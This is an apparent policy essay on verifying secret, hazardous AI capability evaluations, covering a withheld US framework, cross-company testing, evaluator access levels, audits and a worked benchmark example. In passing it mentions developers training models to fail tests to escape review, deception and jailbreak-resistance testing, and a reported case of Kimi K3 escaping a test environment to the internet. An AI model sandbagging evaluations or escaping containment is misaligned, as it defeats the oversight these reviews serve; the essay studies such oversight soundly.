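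On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations or privilege |
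| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations or privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The index alone shows that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record they found on legal authority was a draft from before Trump signed the order. They said they drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, so at least some partners are apparently existing customers of the AI companies. The index mentions no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

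Some of the grounds look stronger than others. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August a White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the first official may have spoken imprecisely. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits a draft better than a finished document that officials had already shown to a group of companies. A judge could examine the records privately and decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by November 6.

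### Why keep the tests secret?

In its October letter, the government argued that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It has not publicly explained how, but publishing the benchmark itself might do harm. A realistic test of hacking ability could contain working attacks, perhaps on flaws that nobody has repaired. It might also show foreign agencies which attacks the NSA finds difficult. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and so escape the review.

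The names of trusted partners may need to be kept secret for other reasons. AI companies don't want rivals to see who their customers are, and a thief could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. Neither reason justifies hiding the criteria officials use to choose partners.

### Can hidden criteria build trust?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people want AI models tested so that someone besides the company can check its claims. If outsiders don't know the criteria or who the evaluators are, they have to take the word of the White House and the companies. Secrecy also makes it easier to suspect officials of favouritism, whether they approve a model or hold one back. Cato asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

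This argument depends on the assumption that the tests are meant to reassure the public. The order's stated aim is narrower: to give defenders early access to powerful models so that they can protect hospitals, banks and utilities. A secret benchmark can serve that aim, because repairing a hospital's software makes the hospital safer whether or not its managers trust the test.

Cato's criticism becomes stronger once a company releases a model that has been through the review. Customers will probably assume that the government found nothing alarming, even if officials never announce a verdict. But customers can't tell whether the reviewers found no danger, found one and accepted it, or ran out of time.

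### Federally funded assessors

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned with who inside the government can catch a mistake. If the NSA's director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can notice an error. The NSA's mixed record of vouching for its own cryptography is another reason to have someone else check.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, which include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are independent or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation's candidates include the MITRE security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which hosted the SKIPJACK reviewers in 1993. An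 assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services through a similar procedure. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

These centres have staff and buildings suited to secret work, and restrictions on outside contracts mean that they don't depend on money from AI companies. The Federation treats their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and these probably would help them get access quickly. But the centres depend on the government, and one that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. The assessors would also need permission to criticise the benchmark or write their own tasks.

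The Federation acknowledges that another step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, facilities and staff. Money could still be a problem, since the order relies on existing budgets. Time may be harder to find because the review lasts at most 30 days. If an assessor needed ten of them, the agencies would have only 20 left unless they worked in parallel. Each new assessor would also give attackers another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attacks.

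### Which parts need to be secret?

Cato accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definitions or the criteria. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, although the exact threshold is a hard case:

| Part of the process | What someone could do with it | What outsiders lose if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
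| Test tasks and attack methods | Copy an attack, or train a model to fail | A check on whether the tasks are realistic and correctly marked |
| Exact threshold | Adjust a model to score just below it | A way to tell whether officials have moved it |
| Definition of a covered model | Very little | A way for companies to know whether the rules apply to them |
| Procedure, including any appeal | Little | A way to tell whether officials treat companies alike |
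| Reviewers' qualifications | Little, if their names stay private | A reason to think the reviewers are competent |
| Error rates | Little | A sense of how much weight to give a result |

The reported definition seems too vague to help an attacker. One source paraphrased it to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies need a more exact definition to decide whether to submit a model, as does anyone trying to judge whether officials apply the rule fairly.

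Error rates would be useful and fairly safe to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model counts as covered if it completes at least 50. A model that completes 45% of such tasks in the long run should fall below the threshold, but it would reach 50 by luck about 18% of the time. Officials could publish that error rate without revealing any of the tasks.

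That figure would cover only sampling error. To find out whether the benchmark predicts real harm, officials would have to compare their decisions with later events, for instance by counting how many models that scored below the threshold were later used in successful attacks. This is more feasible than in biology, because real cyberattacks are common.

In August, senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Dividing material this way works only if the public part gives enough of the reasoning for readers to judge the conclusion, which JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium did not do.

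### What Britain's institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute has a more secure position in its government than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calls the British institute the primary office for overseeing the most advanced AI, and contrasts it with CAISI, which the White House was able to sideline. The British institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year.

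The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows what a government can publish about a dangerous ability. The two institutes named the model and reported that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations", a subject close to that of the classified American benchmark. Because the finding was public, readers could compare it with a researcher's report in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

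But the Kimi K3 assessment was easy to publish. Anyone can download the model, so the institutes were not revealing an unreleased product, and neither government had much reason to spare Moonshot embarrassment. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of what Britain would publish about an alarming result from an unreleased American model, which a company might share only in confidence.

The American framework could also affect what the British institute gets to test. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unsettled whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the leading American models, and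 the public could lose the kind of findings that the American centre no longer publishes.

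## Which of these mechanisms could work for hazardous AI evaluations?

Every older way of checking secret science depended on certain conditions, such as a second, equally skilled laboratory or a secret that stayed the same while people examined it. AI testing already meets some of these conditions, and companies or governments could create others.

| Mechanism | What it depends on | Does AI testing have it? |
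|---|---|---|
| Assessment by a matched rival | Equal skill, separate tools and little money riding on the result | Skill and tools, yes, but the companies compete for customers |
| A cleared outside panel | Good access, enough time and freedom to publish | Sometimes, though often for only a few days |
| Prepublication review | A small field and a reviewer who understands the work | The field is small but has no agreed reviewer |
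| Selective sharing | Someone willing to run it, which the H5N1 plan never had | Only in part, through the companies' own networks |
| Verification without disclosure | A trusted reference to compare with | The hardware exists, but no questions are known to predict an attack |
| Scheduled later release | A fixed record that critics still care about | Yes, if companies keep their tests and old models |

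### A rival company with its own tests

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's warheads because each has the skill to build its own model of the other's weapon. The leading AI companies also have comparable skills. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI examined whether the models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get around their safety training, invented facts, or deceived people. This was not a hazardous evaluation, because OpenAI studied how the models tended to behave rather than how much harm they could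 help someone cause.

The results show why a second set of tests is useful. On questions of fact, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models answered far more often, and got more answers right and more wrong. The ranking of Claude and o3 therefore depends on whether the test counts errors or correct answers. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI's staff allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

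OpenAI had written many of its tests by searching for prompts that made its own models fail. Claude did well on one such test of conflicting instructions, which OpenAI expected, since Claude might have weaknesses that the test didn't cover. But OpenAI also ran 13 invented work situations designed to tempt a model into deception, 100 times each. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed nearly all of the situations against its own. Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing. Companies tend to look for the faults they already know about, so swapping tests can find others.

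Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. To test for biological weapons risks before release, a company would have to give a rival an unreleased model, preferably without its safety training. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists competitors among the main actors who might steal a model, for instance by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. Rivals are therefore among the least welcome assessors, even though they are the best qualified.

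Money also weakens the comparison with the weapons laboratories. Their directors valued a process with no winner or loser, but an AI company may gain customers if it finds a rival's model dangerous, or may go easy on the rival because it expects to be tested next. Companies could reduce both risks by agreeing not to advertise the findings and by sending them first to a body that sells no AI. They could also use secure hardware to hide the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer.

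A company can also test a rival's public model without exchanging secrets. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an October 2025 study that tested models from several companies with more than 300,000 queries about conflicting values. But the rival's safeguards would normally be on, and the results would come after the model's release.

### Does competition law forbid it?

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and in 2026 it became a serious worry for AI companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September over an alleged deal to slow AI development. The dispute did not concern testing, and the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

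For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

Mutual testing should be easier to defend, because each company can still decide alone what to release and when. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a special exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But official opinions often take months, according to the law and policy site Just Security. A company that wants a rival to test a model due out in three weeks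 can't wait that long.

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an antitrust exemption for rivals that exchange "information or assistance" in good faith about certain AI security risks. Running a test for a competitor could count as assistance, depending on how officials and judges read the definitions. The U.S. Senate has a related bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation. Companies have sought a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", or building barriers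 against competitors.

Cross-testing probably needs less than any of this, only quick guidance that it is lawful and a contract that bars the companies from discussing prices or release dates. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### How much access would a panel need?

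The SKIPJACK reviewers could run the cipher and publish their conclusions, but had only about five weeks. AI evaluators have often had less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They propose three levels of access, so that companies and evaluators can at least describe what an evaluator received:

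| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as how probable the model considers each possible next word | A substantial amount | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect the model's internal workings fully and retrain it | Comprehensive details | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

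Deeper access reduces the risk that a test misses a dangerous ability. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong. With AL1, the evaluator sees only the wrong answer. With AL2, the evaluator may see that the model gave the right answer a 45% probability, so a slightly better prompt might have produced it. With AL3, the evaluator can retrain the model to see what someone who stole it could get out of it.

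Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But choosing a level by how risky the model seems is circular, because a company that expects little risk would offer AL1, and evaluators with AL1 are the least able to show that the company is wrong. The panel could choose the level instead, or start with a short period of deep access.

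Companies have real reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access could contribute to different security failures. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of their ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
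|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Medium | High | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Reading evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

They judged permission to change a model's internals the riskiest form of access overall, and queries and evaluation data the least risky. They call the ratings indicative because the evidence for some threats is still theoretical. The ratings cover only the dangers of giving evaluators access. A company that relied on them alone would always find a reason to give less access, so it also needs an estimate of what evaluators would miss if their access were restricted.

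The last row is encouraging for a panel that wants to check the questions. The members would not need access to the model's internals, and the main danger would be that they might carelessly leak what they read.

### Audits that expire, and who pays for them

How much a reader should trust a panel depends only partly on its access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit gives. AAL-1, their recommended baseline, is the best of current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more private information and covers risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, so by this account no audit today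 can. The SKIPJACK reviewers, who relied on the NSA's account of its own work, had the same limitation.

A warhead changes slowly enough for a yearly letter to be useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change. A finding about a model without internet access, for instance, would lapse when the company gave the model a search tool.

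Funding also differs. The government paid for the reviews of its own weapons, an arrangement with its own problems, but AI developers often pay the outsiders who assess them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

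These are sensible safeguards, although several contributors work for organisations that would probably do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The safeguards don't give auditors a right to enter. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits when governments buy AI, which would give a company a reason to admit auditors it might otherwise refuse. Assessors from federally funded research centres would depend less on AI companies for money, but more on the government.

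### Review and sharing without a power to classify

Few people write hazardous AI evaluations, so a voluntary review like the one for cryptography manuscripts might be manageable. But no reviewer has the NSA's combination of expertise and recognised authority, and companies have no general power to classify information. A company can bind only the people who sign its contracts, so an academic who independently writes a similar test has no obligation to the company to keep it secret.

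Reviewers would also have little time, because companies usually publish a model report when they release the model. But companies often use the same test on several models, so reviewers could approve the description of the test once and then look only at what is new. Unlike the NSA's reviewers, they should also judge whether the work is sound.

Selective sharing would give specialists the parts that reviewers cut. Developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or smaller companies. Developers can warn each other through such a network, but it can't give them criticism from people with no stake in the industry.

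A list of approved recipients also gives limited protection. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

Reviewers of an AI test only have to read it and comment, so they could work in a supervised room without taking a copy. Logs could record who read what, and accounts could expire automatically. By contrast, the scientists who wanted the H5N1 details might have needed them in their own laboratories, to compare with viruses they were finding.

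An organisation would still have to take the job, which none was willing to do in 2012. It would need public admission rules, an appeals process for people it turned away, and export licences for some foreign specialists.

### Hidden verification and later release

Secure hardware can already prove a model's score on secret questions. But evaluators have no equivalent of the trusted reference warhead, so competent people would have to approve the questions first. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate.

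Scheduled release would let far more people look for mistakes. Outsiders got the design of SKIPJACK five years after the review, the DES design rules 17 years after the government adopted the cipher, and the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds after 26 years. These delays were tolerable because people were still using the technology, or at least still arguing about it, when the information came out. An AI model may be obsolete in a year, so a verdict on its safety tests five years later would be of little use to customers.

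AI tests have a natural moment for release, though. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators can then retire it, and it no longer matters if developers train on it. The information hazard may remain, because instructions for altering a virus can still be dangerous after the test is out of date. Evaluators could publish the prompts, the marks, and the safe questions with their answers, and leave the dangerous questions with the custodian.

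The company would have to commit to this before the test and specify the event or date that triggers release. It should not decide for itself when an exception applies. A government could withhold JASON's findings after the work was done, and a company with the same freedom would be most likely to use it when a test had gone badly.

### Cheap reruns, but no test explosion

AI evaluators can repeat a test far more easily than weapons designers could. Several teams can test identical copies of a model at the same time, and a company that keeps an old model can let someone recheck a result years later.

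Repetition helps less than it might seem to. A score varies partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and partly because another set of questions would have been easier or harder. If V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, W is the average variance between attempts at the same question, n is the number of questions and k is the number of attempts at each, then

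error = √((V + W/k)/n).

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of 100 questions and a 20% chance for each of another 100. V is then 0.09 and W is 0.16. One attempt at each question gives an error of 3.5 percentage points, and ten attempts at each reduce it to 2.3. A million attempts at each would still leave an error of 2.1 points, which only more questions can reduce.

Neither helps with the lack of ground truth, since no safe trial can show whether someone would go on to build a weapon. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are too slow to use for approving each release. But evaluators could run one every year or two to check how well written tests predict what people can do in the lab, and adjust their thresholds accordingly.

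### Who counts as a peer?

The National Academies defined a peer as someone independent of the work who could have done it. For a hazardous AI evaluation, peers would be staff of a rival developer, a government testing institute or a specialist organisation such as SecureBio. They can judge whether the prompts were good enough and whether the biology is right.

They may be less good at judging construct validity, which is whether the test measures what the company claims. Social scientists who study measurement have long dealt with this problem, because intelligence and trust also can't be observed directly. Critics of AI benchmarks have studied it too. Neither group would be an obvious choice for a cleared panel. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity, but the expertise they list is in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They would let auditors subcontract,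 so an auditor could hire a measurement specialist.

One reason to admit these people is that insiders share assumptions. A visitor who had never worked on weapons found Sandia's mathematical error, and newcomers might ask why a company is comparing its model with experts when the most likely attacker is a novice. Critics who don't build models or sell tests also have less to lose if a popular test turns out to be meaningless.

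The strongest objection is that every additional reader could leak the questions. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the total risk would be about 5% with five readers and 8% with eight. That could be too high for questions involving detailed help with a pandemic virus. Some critics also know little virology and might mistake a necessary simplification for a flaw. Others may reject any test because they object to the whole enterprise, which doesn't help a company that must soon decide whether to release a model.

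Critics who are admitted also take risks, because a confidentiality agreement could restrict what they say afterwards and a company could use their names to reassure the public. The members of the Public Cryptography Study Group did not seek clearances, and a benchmark critic might reasonably make the same choice.

Most of the disagreement disappears if different people see different material. A measurement specialist mainly needs the company's exact claim, the skill each question is supposed to test, the comparison group and the results for each question. The virus names and laboratory details can stay hidden. For example, if trained virologists do no better than beginners on a question, it probably doesn't measure expertise, and a statistician can see this without reading the question.

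Some flaws, such as a clue that gives away the answer, will be visible only in the full text. A virologist with access could look for these at the specialist's request. This would add little risk, and it is hard to justify excluding people who study flawed tests from a process meant to find such tests. These specialists should also be free to publish their view of the method, even if they agree to keep details of the content secret.

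### The 200-question test again

The invented company in the opening section reported that its model scored 38% on 200 hidden biology questions, while experts scored 45%, and concluded that the risk was low. Suppose it now agrees to a procedure that combines all six mechanisms.

Before the test, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its questions, its answer key and its danger threshold, which is the experts' score. A cleared panel then reads the questions. At 20 minutes per question, each member needs about 67 hours. That is more than evaluators could manage in the few days they often get with a model, but the panel can start before the model exists.

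The panel finds that 20 entries in the answer key are wrong and removes those questions. Assume neither the model nor the experts got credit for them. The model's score is now 76 out of 180, or 42%, and the experts' score is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The panel also notices that the safeguards were on and that the model refused 27 of the remaining questions. It got about half of the others right. With the safeguards off, it gets about half of the 27 right too and reaches 50%, level with the experts.

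A rival company then tests the model with its own prompts and tools, on secure hardware that hides the questions and the model. The score rises to 60%, which is 10 points above the experts. The error on that gap is about 5 points, so the model is probably ahead, though chance could still explain the result. The rival also writes its own questions and gets a similar score, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the original test.

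Reviewers remove the dangerous details, and the company publishes the rest with any dissent from the panel. Approved specialists can read the full version in a supervised room. When the test is retired, the safe questions become public.

| Step | Doubt it removes or reduces | Doubt that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The company changed the threshold after seeing the score | The threshold was a poor one |
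| Cleared panel | The key was wrong, or refusals hid the model's ability | The panel overlooked something or was too friendly |
| Rival's test | Weak prompting or peculiar questions kept the score down | Both companies share a blind spot, or a better method exists |
| Secure hardware | Someone swapped the model or altered the questions | The company later changes the model |
| Prepublication review | The company cut an embarrassing result and called it dangerous | Readers can't check the details that reviewers removed |
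| Selective sharing | Only the chosen panel could look for errors | The custodian excluded the best critic |
| Later release | The public can never check the panel's work | The most dangerous questions stay secret |

The company can no longer say that its model is worse than experts, and the result counts as a warning under the company's own threshold. A measurement specialist on the panel would still object that experts were the wrong comparison. The company could test novices on the same questions with and without the model's help, and later run a laboratory trial with harmless tasks. Even then, nobody could say how much a score of 60% raises the chance of an attack.
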